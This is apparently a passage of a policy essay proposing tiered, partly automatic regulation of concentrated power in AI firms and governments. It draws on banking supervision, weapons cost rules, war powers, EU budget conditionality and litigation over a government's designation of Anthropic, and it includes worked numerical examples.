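| Well capitalised | At least 10 / 8 / 6.5 / 5 | No payout that would leave the bank undercapitalised | Whether unsafe practices justify treating it as one category lower |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8 / 6 / 4.5 / 4 | Same | Same |
| Undercapitalised | Below any of 8 / 6 / 4.5 / 4 | Recovery plan within 45 days; no growth in assets outside an accepted plan; approval needed for acquisitions, branches and new kinds of business | Whether to accept the plan; whether to add measures from the next row |
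| Significantly undercapitalised | Below any of 6 / 4 / 3 / 3 | No bonuses or pay rises for senior executives without approval | Which measures to take from a list that includes selling shares, dismissing directors and selling subsidiaries |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2 or less, as a share of total assets | No payments on certain debts after 60 days; no unusual transactions without approval | Receivership within 90 days, or a documented alternative |

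The duties in the third column begin automatically on the day a bank's quarterly report is due, when the OCC treats the bank as knowing its category. If an undercapitalised bank fails to file its recovery plan on time, it moves to the stricter rules of the next category. For measures that the regulator chooses, the bank normally gets at least 14 days to respond. In urgent cases the OCC can act first and hear an appeal within 60 days, while its order stays in force.

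Some measures fall between automatic and discretionary. When a bank is significantly undercapitalised, the law presumes that the regulator will make it sell shares or merge, restrict its dealings with affiliates, and limit the interest it pays on deposits. The regulator can omit one of these measures only if it finds that the measure would not serve the law's purpose. The burden of rebutting the presumption therefore falls on the regulator, whereas under the Digital Markets Act it falls on the firm. There is no such presumption for ordering a bank to sell a subsidiary.

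In receivership, an appointed receiver takes control of the bank and winds it up. Officials can delay this, but they must repeatedly and formally approve the delay. The supervisor can choose an alternative only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees in writing, and that choice lapses after 90 days unless the supervisor renews it. If the bank's capital is still critically low after about nine months, a receiver must take over unless the bank passes several tests of recovery and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable.

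### Late alarms and slow supervisors

The system grew out of a complaint about supervisors' discretion. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet capital standards. Supervisors preferred to work informally with the banks, and about half of the cases did not improve. In 37 cases, the auditors thought supervisors could and should have acted more strongly. They recommended a "tripwire system" tied to specific unsafe practices.

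Congress adopted the tripwires later that year but tied the mandatory ones mainly to capital. It put standards for management, loan quality and earnings in a separate section that gave regulators more discretion.

The 2008 financial crisis tested this choice. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010, and 270 of them failed. Another 25 banks failed without triggering the system. All 270 failures cost the deposit insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 per cent for the other 25. After adjustment for the banks' financial condition, the difference was 1 to 3 percentage points and not statistically significant.

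The main reason is that capital is a late signal. A bank's loans go bad first, and its capital falls only when it records the losses. GAO found that bad loans, low earnings and a shortage of assets a bank could sell quickly all gave warning one to two years ahead.

Supervisors had often noticed the problems themselves. Of 252 failed banks that the auditors checked, 82.5 per cent had appeared on a watch list in the two years before failure, typically 631 days beforehand. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, 28 per cent received no enforcement action outside the capital system until their last 90 days.

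*Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the inspectors general of the FDIC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, reached a similar conclusion. Regulators had generally applied the capital rules as required, which limited their freedom to be lenient with weak banks. But they made little use of the separate section on management and loan quality, because they considered their other powers more flexible. The mandatory rules did overcome regulators' hesitation, but often applied too late to save much of a bank.

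Regulators counted it as a benefit when banks kept extra capital to stay out of the lower categories, but this evidence cannot show how many banks did so. Officials also told the auditors that the rules helped state regulators close banks despite heavy political pressure, and that the 90-day period gave potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank and bid more for it.

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, never set off any of the triggers. At the end of 2022 it had $15.5 billion of capital and about $15.2 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Accounting rules kept those losses out of its capital ratios, so it still counted as well capitalised. In August 2022 supervisors had rated its capital 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to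 5. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day, too soon for a 90-day deadline to be of any use.

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks, according to regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). The Federal Reserve (2023) admitted that its supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". In testimony to the Senate banking committee, Kupiec (2023) argued that supervisors already had ample powers to fix the problems they found. That seems right, and it suggests giving an AI regulator strong discretionary powers would not be enough. The law should also set a deadline for each serious audit finding, after which fines begin unless the regulator publishes a reason for waiting. These fines belong on the separate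 scale for breaches.

### Limits that firms apply to themselves

The international Basel rules contain a restriction that needs even less from officials. Banks must hold common equity of at least 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent. A bank that has used part of its buffer may keep operating normally, but it has to retain more of its earnings:

| Common equity ratio | Share of earnings the bank must keep |
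|---|---|
| Above 7% | No requirement |
| Above 6.375%, up to 7% | 40% |
| Above 5.75%, up to 6.375% | 60% |
| Above 5.125%, up to 5.75% | 80% |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% |

A bank with a ratio of 6 per cent that earned €1 billion could therefore spend at most €400 million on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. A G-SIB's surcharge widens the buffer, so the limits start at a higher ratio. The bank can calculate its limit before its board meets, and investors can roughly check it from published accounts. The regulator doesn't have to decide anything unless the bank breaks the rule.

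An AI ladder could use similar limits on actions that are easy to identify. For example, the law could prohibit Firm A from signing an exclusive contract for computing capacity that would take its share above 25 per cent. Firm A's lawyers would check the figure before signing, as a bank's finance department does before paying a dividend. This approach would work less well for a duty to treat rivals fairly, because Firm A could honestly disagree with the regulator about what fairness required.

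### Weighing a false alarm against a delay

A simple test helps to decide which measures should start before a hearing. Let p be the chance that an alarm is true, L the harm done by each month of delay, d the number of months a hearing takes, and C the cost of imposing the measure wrongly. Waiting for the hearing costs p × L × d on average, because delay does harm only if the alarm is true. Acting at once costs (1 − p) × C, because the measure is wrong only if the alarm is false. The measure should therefore be automatic when

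p × L × d > (1 − p) × C.

Suppose p is 0.8, L is 10 and d is 12, with all harm measured in the same arbitrary units. The left side is 0.8 × 10 × 12 = 96. If a mistaken audit does 5 units of harm, the right side is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the audit should start immediately. If a mistaken divestiture does 1,000 units of harm, the right side is 200, so the regulator should wait.

The table adds two interventions of intermediate cost. Its last two columns show when the regulator would be justified in acting before a hearing. One gives how likely the alarm must be to be true if a hearing takes 12 months, and the other gives how long a hearing must take if the alarm is 80 per cent likely to be true.

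| Measure | Cost if wrong | Right side at p = 0.8 | Act first if p is above | Act first if the hearing takes more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 5 | 1 | 0.04 | 4 days |
| Freeze on a merger | 20 | 4 | 0.14 | 2 weeks |
| Access obligation | 100 | 20 | 0.45 | 2.5 months |
| Divestiture | 1,000 | 200 | 0.89 | 25 months |

The access obligation is the most sensitive to the length of the hearing. With a year-long hearing, it should start at once, since the left side is 96 and the right side is 20. But if Firm A has only 45 days to make its case, as proposed in the previous section, the left side falls to 0.8 × 10 × 1.5 = 12, and waiting is better. When automatic action comes out ahead only because the agency is slow, a faster hearing can be the better solution.

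The test should not use the same p for an audit and a divestiture. An audit is justified if Firm A's share is above the threshold, but a divestiture is justified only if lighter measures have also failed and a separation would help. If the share is 90 per cent certain to be above the threshold, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the other two conditions both hold, p is 0.9 for an audit but 0.45 for a divestiture. At 0.9 the test would favour automatic divestiture, because the left side is 108 and the right side is 100. At 0.45 the left side is 54 and the right side is 550, so the test does not favour it.

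The test also assumes that monthly harm stays constant. If a leading firm's advantage helps it gain more advantage, each month of delay does more harm than the last. With harm that starts at 10 and grows by 10 per cent a month, a year's delay causes total harm of about 214 instead of 120, which raises the left side from 96 to 171. That still does not justify automatic divestiture at p = 0.8, but it comes much closer.

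The cost of a mistake can depend on time too. An access obligation that the regulator can cancel costs the firm a certain amount, c, for each month it wrongly applies. If cancelling it costs nothing extra, C equals c × d, and the number of months cancels out:

p × L > (1 − p) × c.

The length of the hearing does not matter for a fully reversible measure. Opening an interface is close to fully reversible, but sharing data is not.

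For simplicity, the test also assumes that the hearing is free and always correct, and that an automatic measure starts working at once. It needs a common unit for harm to the public and cost to the firm. Choosing that unit is a political judgement that legislators should make openly when they set each tier.

A regulator could estimate p from the first years of disclosure by counting how often an audit confirmed that a firm had crossed a threshold. A high figure would not prove that the threshold was in the right place, because a trigger that comes late also produces few false alarms. Of the 569 banks that triggered prompt corrective action, only 30 were open and clearly healthy by the end of the period, partly because the trigger came so late. GAO notes that a more sensitive trigger would catch more troubled banks but also disturb more healthy ones.

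### Assigning each tier

The table below combines these results with the illustrative deadlines proposed in earlier sections.

| Measure | How it starts | Executor | Appeal | Time limit | Staff and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: reports and audits | Automatic | Firm reports; an auditor appointed by the regulator checks | Measurement body for the count; a judge for disputed demands for records | First report within 45 days | Accountants and data centre engineers; leases, chip orders, share registers |
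| Tier 2: freeze on covered deals | Automatic | Firm holds off; competition authority monitors | Court | Hearing within 30 days; lapses after 90 unless the authority opens a full review | Merger lawyers; draft contracts |
| Tier 2: decision on the deal | Presumed harmful if the firm buys a competitor or a company its competitors need; otherwise discretionary | Competition authority | Court | 25 working days, plus 90 for serious cases | Economists and engineers; the firm's internal plans |
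| Tier 3: access obligations | Presumed necessary unless the firm rebuts this | Agency sets terms; firm supplies access; trustee tests it | Court, usually while access continues | 45 days to rebut | Software engineers and pricing specialists; cost records, test accounts |
| Tier 4: separation | Case opens automatically; the order is discretionary | Independent board brings the case; court orders and supervises | Higher court | Opens within 20 working days; decision within a year | Systems engineers and valuers; resolution plan, record of earlier tiers |

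In the EU, the Commission could order a separation itself, subject to review by the courts. In either system, the engineers should plan the division while the case is under way, so that the hearing delays any separation by less than a year. This shorter delay reduces the left side of the test and weakens the argument for skipping the hearing.

### Who should make the decisions

A firm can carry out duties that depend on facts it knows and actions it controls, such as filing a report or refusing a prohibited contract. An auditor can confirm the figures, but neither the firm nor the auditor should decide which tier applies, in the auditor's case because it has no mandate to weigh the interests of rivals and customers.

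An agency is well suited to setting access terms, which require frequent technical decisions. If Firm A replaces its model, rivals cannot wait for a trial to learn whether they may use the new one. But an agency that deals with the same company every week may become too accommodating. PBS's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure* describes supervisors who saw growing problems but were unwilling to be hard on the bank's management. Officials may be captured this way simply because they want to preserve a good working relationship, even if no one offers them a bribe or a job.

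Automatic triggers reduce the opportunities for capture, but some judgement has to remain for cases that the figures don't reflect. Under the U.S. Code's version of prompt corrective action for credit unions, their supervisory board may treat a credit union as if it were in a lower category only for reasons related to its safety and soundness, and it may not delegate that power. The OCC has a similar power over banks, but it must first give notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and it cannot use the power to put a bank in the lowest category.

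An AI ladder should adopt all of these limits. A small independent board, voting publicly, could move Firm A up by one tier if the indicators clearly understated its power, but never into the separation tier. The board could not move the firm because of the firm's political opinions or the answers its products give. Members should serve fixed, staggered terms, although this protects them only if the government cannot dismiss them at will.

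Courts are better protected from both the firm and the government, but they are slow. The American search case against Google took almost five years to produce a remedy. That delay is barely tolerable for a decision to break up a company and far too long for setting the price of an interface. Legislators should set the thresholds, the duties and the procedure for changing them. If they also chose which firms to move between tiers, every decision would invite donations and retaliation. An industry-funded body modelled on FINRA could supply technical tests, but it should not assign its own members to tiers.

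### Finding the staff and reaching foreign firms

Even a determined regulator can lack the staff to act. Silicon Valley Bank's assets doubled twice in five years, and once they passed $100 billion, the bank became subject to stricter supervision by a different section of the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General found that the regional team had too few examiners and too little experience with large, complex banks, and that the new section was slow to staff its own team.

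AI companies can grow faster than banks, so the regulator should begin recruiting before a firm reaches a new tier. If the threshold is 20 per cent and Firm A's share is rising by one percentage point a quarter, recruiting from 16 per cent gives the regulator a year. It could also keep engineers from universities and other agencies on call, with rules against working for the firms they examine. If it still lacked the staff for an access obligation, it would do better to order access to one important interface and check that the firm complies than to order access to ten without checking any.

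Regulators have less power over foreign companies. Suppose Firm A has its headquarters and most of its data centres in the United States but sells its models in Europe. European regulators can require reports and fair access as conditions of selling there, but they cannot easily make Firm A sell an American data centre without help from American authorities. They could threaten to exclude it from the European market, as Congress threatened to exclude TikTok from the American one, but this threat is weakest when European hospitals and ministries depend heavily on Firm A. The law should therefore specify, for each tier, what the regulator will do if a foreign government refuses to cooperate. For separation, the realistic fallback may be stricter access terms and public money to help customers switch to other suppliers.

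### Letting one body measure and another act

If a measurement would force an agency to act and the agency would rather not, it has a reason to measure in the firm's favor. It might keep Firm A just below the threshold by counting a lease as temporary or accepting a doubtful definition of AI computing capacity. A separate measurement body would have less reason to do this, because it would not have to fight the resulting court case or explain the consequences to ministers.

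The bank failures show why separation alone is not enough. Agencies put banks on watch lists almost two years early but often did nothing forceful about them. The measurement body should therefore publish each firm's score and the tier it implies, and the acting agency should have to apply that tier or explain publicly within a fixed period why it has not. Bank supervisors have a reason to keep their ratings and warnings confidential, since publishing them could start a run, but announcing that Firm A owned 26 per cent of the world's AI chips would not cause a comparable panic.

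The division would also let several countries share one measurement body, much as the Financial Stability Board publishes a single list of global systemically important banks while national authorities set those banks' capital requirements. Countries could agree on how to count chips even if they disagreed about access obligations or break-ups.

A veto over delays could be another safeguard. In banking, the FDIC must agree before a supervisor can postpone receivership, and its insurance fund usually pays if the delay makes matters worse. No institution in AI is harmed so directly by delay, but the measurement body could have a similar veto. The acting agency would need that body's written agreement to suspend a tier, and the suspension would lapse after 90 days unless both renewed it.

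Dividing the work between two bodies requires more staff, and Firm A could try to exploit disagreements between them. Officials who never enforce a rule may also fail to notice how companies evade it. The two bodies could reduce this problem by regularly exchanging staff and evidence, provided that the acting agency could not change the count. The division works best for chips, revenue and shareholdings. It works less well for judgements such as how long a ministry would need to replace its supplier. The two bodies might reasonably disagree about these, so publishing a range would be more honest than publishing a single figure.

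The firm would focus its lobbying on the measurement body, because a small change in method could save it from an expensive tier. That body therefore also needs outside scrutiny. In banking, the U.S. Code requires an inspector general to review the supervisor's work whenever a failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, and to report within six months. An AI company's growing power would not cause a loss that could trigger such a review. A statute could instead require an outside inspector to review both bodies whenever a firm had stayed above the third-tier threshold for two years.

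## When the power being measured belongs to a government

Every executor discussed so far belongs to a state or answers to one, and each tier is designed for a state acting on a company. The tiers don't fit a case where the power has built up in the state itself, for example under a president whose AI systems run much of the army, the police and the civil service. The executive would then be both the party being measured and the usual executor. It could miscount, dismiss the person doing the counting, or ignore the result.

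A government and a company can also build up power together. Suppose a government excuses Firm A from its access obligations in exchange for sole use of the firm's unreleased models. Firm A's market shares stay the same and the government's chip holdings don't grow, so neither would cross a new threshold if scored separately. The measurement body should score the two as one actor whenever a contract gives the government exclusive use of a model or gives the firm relief from a tier's requirements.

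### What to count in a government

Market shares don't help measure a government's power, because every government already has a near-monopoly on police and courts. But AI can change how many people a leader has to rely on.

Suppose each person who handles an unlawful order has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If the order needs 50 officers, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5 per cent. If an automated system can carry out the same order with only three people involved, the chance is 0.9³ ≈ 73 per cent. This example exaggerates the contrast, because real officers influence one another and a single refusal seldom stops an army. But it shows why the number of people in control is worth measuring.

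| Indicator | What an inspector would count | How the executive could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Functions run by AI | Share of arrests, benefit refusals, surveillance orders and uses of force without an individual human decision | Have one official approve hundreds of decisions an hour |
| People able to direct the systems | Smallest group that can change a system's instructions | Add signatories whom the leader can dismiss at will |
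| Refused oversight | Requests from courts, auditors and legislators that get no answer within 30 days | Classify a system so that nobody knows to ask about it |
| Dependence on one supplier | Share of these functions that would stop if the supplier withdrew | Buy through contractors |

Refused oversight is the best candidate for an automatic trigger, because the body that made the request has its own record of the refusal. Dependence on one supplier is harder to interpret, because high dependence gives the supplier power over the government, while low dependence lets the government replace any supplier that objects to an order. Supplier dependence should therefore help interpret the other indicators but not raise the tier by itself.

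The tiers below follow the same order as those for firms, with invented thresholds.

| Tier | What applies to the executive | Trigger | Executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yearly report to the legislature and an inspector-general audit | AI runs 10 per cent of any coercive function | Agency reports; inspector general checks |
| 2 | New uses need the consent of a second branch | AI runs 25 per cent, or fewer than ten people can direct the system | Legislature, or a court for individual warrants |
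| 3 | Funding for the system stops | The agency refuses an audit for 60 days or acts without consent | Legislature |
| 4 | Legal authority to use the system expires | Two years pass without a vote to renew it | Nobody has to act |

An agency has no property in its powers, so it lacks the right to a hearing that protects Firm A, but the separation of powers limits who can restrain it. A 1985 American law set yearly limits on the budget deficit and had the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, work out automatic spending cuts whenever the deficit exceeded those limits. The Supreme Court struck down that mechanism in 1986 because Congress can remove the Comptroller General, and an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law. GAO could therefore measure an agency's use of AI but could not order the agency to stop. Congress can get around this by funding each system one year at a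 time, so that the money runs out unless Congress votes for more.

Inspectors general have the opposite weakness. They work inside the agencies they examine, and the president can remove most of them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 in one night. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. GAO would be the safer auditor for the first tier, since the president cannot dismiss its head.

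### Weapons programmes that exceed their budgets

In the United States, rising costs can already trigger a presumption that a government programme will be terminated. The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the Department of Defense to tell Congress when the unit cost of a major weapons programme rises past either of two thresholds. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives the threshold figures.

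| Breach | Rise over current estimate | Rise over original estimate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% | Report to Congress |
| Critical | 25% | 50% | Termination, unless the defence secretary certifies within 60 days that the programme is essential to national security |

Congress added the right-hand threshold in its defence legislation for 2006. Until then, as *Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2011) explains, the department could avoid a breach by adopting a new estimate. If an aircraft's cost rose from $100 million to $124 million and the department made that the new baseline, a further rise to $154 million would count as 24 per cent, but the rise from the original figure would be 54 per cent, a critical breach. A ladder for governments needs the same protection, or an agency could keep redefining "coercive function" to stay below 10 per cent.

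The presumption of termination dates from 2009, and secretaries can easily rebut it. *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, cites a 2016 count of 37 programmes with breaches since 2007. The Act ended four of them, or about 11 per cent. That share understates the risk to a programme in serious trouble, since the 37 include significant breaches, which never threaten termination. But the Sentinel missile programme survived even an 81 per cent cost increase, because the secretary certified it.

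The reporting duty may have had more effect. The Congressional Research Service reports an average of 2.4 breaches a year for the decade from 2012, down from about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997. Managers may have controlled costs better to avoid an embarrassing report, although the decline could have other causes. Some breaches are weak evidence of bad management. If the department orders fewer aircraft, for example, the development cost is spread over fewer of them and the unit cost rises.

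The official who issues the certificate also runs the department that wants the weapon. For AI systems, the power to rebut the presumption should belong to someone else, such as a legislative committee on which the opposition has a veto.

### The sixty-day clock

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 has a stricter default. A president who sends forces into hostilities must notify Congress within 48 hours and end their involvement within 60 days unless Congress authorises it. The president may take up to 30 more days to withdraw the forces safely.

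No US president appears to have ended a military operation because the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit expired. In 1999 Bill Clinton's lawyers argued that Congress had authorised the 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia by funding it. In 2011 Barack Obama's administration argued that air strikes on Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under the resolution.

The war with Iran tested the 60-day clock again in 2026. American strikes began on 28 February and President Trump notified Congress on 2 March, so the deadline fell on 1 May. That day he told congressional leaders that hostilities had "terminated", because nobody had exchanged fire since 7 April. The navy was still blockading Iranian ports and more than 50,000 service members remained in the region, according to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that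 a ceasefire pauses or stops the clock, which would have put it at only day 36.

Members of Congress could not agree on the date either. *Trump is supposed to get Congress’ approval* (Rimmer, 2026) reports that some counted to 1 May, some allowed the president another 30 days, and some left the ceasefire out of the count. Some Democrats thought he had never been entitled to 60 days, because Iran had posed no imminent threat.

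The House voted to end the Iran war on 3 June, and the Senate followed on 23 June by 50 votes to 48, as DeCamp (2026) reported in *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution*. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, notes that the two chambers had never before jointly directed a president to withdraw forces under the 1973 War Powers Resolution. They used a concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. But a 1983 Supreme Court ruling suggests that such a resolution does not bind him, because he has no chance to veto it.

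The 60-day clock gave reluctant legislators a reason to act, though the war's unpopularity probably mattered too. Republicans had blocked earlier resolutions, but several said their position would change after day 60, and Senator Susan Collins first voted with the Democrats on the eve of the deadline. The clock failed to limit the president because he could interpret the word that started and stopped it, and because funding continued in the meantime.

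Legal powers that expire unless renewed have worked better. In March 2020 Congress failed to renew Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records through secret court orders. The FBI had to go back to a narrower, older power for new investigations. It needed judges to sign the orders and companies to obey them, and neither would do so without a valid statute. An army that runs AI on its own servers doesn't need that cooperation, so an expiry date would restrain it less.

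### An executor outside the state

The European Union has tried to restrain one of its own members. In September 2018 the European Parliament began proceedings against Hungary under Article 7 of the EU treaty. A country can lose its voting rights under Article 7, but only if every other member government agrees that it is seriously and persistently breaching the EU's values. Hungary had allies who would not agree, and for years the proceedings got no further than hearings.

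Withholding money had more effect. In December 2022 EU governments suspended about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funding under a regulation that protects the EU budget from breaches of the rule of law. They needed only a qualified majority, so a single ally of Hungary could not block the decision. The Commission withheld further sums under other rules. Hungary set up an anti-corruption authority and gave its council of judges more power. It still lost about €1 billion permanently at the end of 2024, because suspended funds lapse after two years if the problem remains.

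The pressure was also open to bargaining. In December 2023 the Commission unlocked about €10 billion for Hungary, one day before a summit at which Prime Minister Viktor Orbán was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission maintained that Hungary's court reforms had met its conditions, but the European Parliament disagreed and sued.

These measures had some force because the EU held money Hungary wanted, could act without Hungary's consent, and needed no new decision for the suspended money to lapse. Few outsiders have comparable leverage over a government with its own chips and models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. That would give allies something to withhold, but a government that expected them to do so would have a strong reason to build everything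 at home.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

A company that supplies AI to a government can sometimes restrain that government by restricting how its models are used. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

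The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel its services as essential to national security. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including work unrelated to the military.

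As described earlier, Anthropic won its challenge to one designation and lost its challenge to the other. The courts applied different statutes and disagreed about the government's motive.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk under the statute | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
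| Did Anthropic qualify? | No, it was openly enforcing contract terms | Yes, it had trained restrictions into its model |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, the company had no chance to respond first | Yes, it received prompt notice and could respond afterwards |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had also retreated from its main technical claim, that Anthropic could access its models after delivery. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

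In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority. He read the statute as concerning what a supplier does to a product, regardless of motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had foreign saboteurs in mind, not an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

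The department has a reasonable argument for changing supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander cannot rely on a model that may refuse a task when planning, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide how the country fights. But these concerns do not justify forbidding a contractor to use Claude for work unrelated to defence.

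A private contract is also a weak check on a government. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If AI surveillance needs a limit, the legislature should set it through the second-tier requirement for consent, and it should apply no matter which company supplies the model. Suppliers could then help enforce the limit if the law protected them from retaliation for refusing an unauthorised use.

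### A ladder as a weapon

The dispute also supports an objection to the ladder for firms. A government that wanted to punish Firm A could audit it repeatedly, freeze its mergers and threaten to break it up in the name of limiting concentration. It could also overlook the growth of a friendly company. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports a warning from seventeen former national security officials that the Washington ruling lets any administration punish "any company that falls out of favor".

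Governments can already do much of this. The action against Anthropic used procurement law, and the order that took Fable 5 offline in June used export controls. Neither required a published measurement. A ladder based on counts would be harder to misuse than those powers, but its upper tiers would add new powers, so it needs strong safeguards.

Published data would let rivals, journalists and foreign regulators recalculate Firm A's tier. Fixed thresholds would help most. If the access tier began at 20 per cent of computing capacity and Firm A had 12 per cent, no official could move the firm into that tier for criticising the president. The two Anthropic rulings show how much the wording matters, since the narrower definition gave the judge something to test, while the broader one covered almost any restriction a developer might build in. The regulator should also audit every firm above the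 first threshold on the same dates, because a government can harass a company by choosing when to inspect it.

Independent appointment is less reliable in the United States because the president can dismiss agency heads. Placing the measurement body under the legislature, or sharing it among several countries as suggested earlier, would protect it better.

Court review helps only if it comes in time. The California judge temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March, about a month after they began. The Washington court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A ladder should therefore automatically suspend any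 move above the first tier that the published figures do not support, until a judge rules.

All of these safeguards depend on courts and legislators who can defy the executive. *The Digital Gorilla* acknowledges a similar limit to its own proposals, which assume a state that can distribute power. If a leader already controls the courts, a law allowing the government to break up AI companies would mostly give that leader another way to seize them. Such a country would do better to adopt only the disclosure tier, with foreign regulators or an international body checking the figures.

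## A complete ladder worked through with numbers

The example ladder below shows how the scoring, deadlines and safeguards from earlier sections would work together. It is not a recommendation, and another designer could reasonably choose different numbers. A firm's score is the average of its shares of AI computing capacity, users, business revenue, government supply and frontier capability, with each percentage point worth 100 points.

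### The rules

| Tier | Enter at | Leave below | Readings needed | Duties | How it starts | Executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 2 of the last 3 | Concentration reports and audits | Automatic | Firm; auditor appointed by the regulator |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 2 of the last 3 | Clearance for covered deals | Freeze is automatic; decision follows a review | Competition authority |
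| 3 | 3,000 | 2,400 | 3 of the last 4 | Access for rivals at regulated prices | Presumption, with 45 days to rebut it | Agency sets terms; trustee tests the service |
| 4 | 4,500 | 3,600 | 4 of the last 5, after two years of access duties | Separation | Case opens automatically; order is discretionary | Independent board, then a court |

Each reading covers one quarter. Firms file their figures within 45 days of the quarter's end, and a separate measurement body publishes the verified scores at the end of the second month after the quarter. A score for the quarter ending 30 June appears on 31 August, and no duty based on it can start before then. To leave a tier, a firm needs as many readings below the exit level as it needed above the entry level.

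A firm with a 100 percent share on two indicators and no share on the others would score 4,000, so only a firm that dominated most of the industry would reach the top tier and face separation.

### Firm A over three years

Suppose tier 1 has been running for two years when the other tiers take effect at the start of year 1. All the figures are invented.

| Quarter | Computing | Users | Revenue | Government | Capability | Score | Tier after publication |
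|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, Q1 | 25% | 40% | 35% | 10% | 30% | 2,800 | 1 |
| Q2 | 25% | 40% | 35% | 10% | 30% | 2,800 | 2 |
| Q3 | 25% | 40% | 35% | 10% | 40% | 3,000 | 2 |
| Q4 | 25% | 40% | 35% | 10% | 30% | 2,800 | 2 |
| Year 2, Q1 | 27% | 41% | 37% | 20% | 30% | 3,100 | 2 |
| Q2 | 28% | 42% | 38% | 22% | 30% | 3,200 | 3 (presumed) |
| Q3 | 28% | 42% | 39% | 21% | 30% | 3,200 | 3 |
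| Q4 | 28% | 41% | 37% | 22% | 20% | 2,960 | 3 |
| Year 3, Q1 | 26% | 37% | 32% | 20% | 20% | 2,700 | 3 |
| Q2 | 24% | 33% | 26% | 15% | 20% | 2,360 | 3 |
| Q3 | 23% | 32% | 25% | 15% | 20% | 2,300 | 3 |
| Q4 | 23% | 31% | 24% | 15% | 20% | 2,260 | 2 |

Firm A's score reaches 3,000 in the third quarter because it gets a fourth model into the industry's top ten. Each place in the top ten is worth 10 percentage points of capability, or 200 points on the score. A rival's release pushes the model out the next quarter, and Firm A stays in tier 2.

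In year 2 a large government contract doubles its share of government supply, and this time the score stays up. The table below shows the resulting procedure and an earlier merger review.

| Date | Event | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August, year 1 | The measurement body publishes a second score of 2,800 | Firm A needs clearance for covered deals |
| 10 January, year 2 | Firm A gives notice that it wants to buy a start-up whose software moves models between different makers' chips | The deal freezes; the authority has 25 working days |
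| 14 February, year 2 | The authority clears the deal, provided that rivals' customers can still use the software | The freeze ends |
| 31 August, year 2 | Three of the last four scores are at least 3,000 | Firm A receives notice of access duties |
| 15 October, year 2 | Firm A files its objections on the last permitted day | The agency has 30 days to decide |
| 30 October, year 2 | The measurement body rejects Firm A's objection to the count | The presumption stands |
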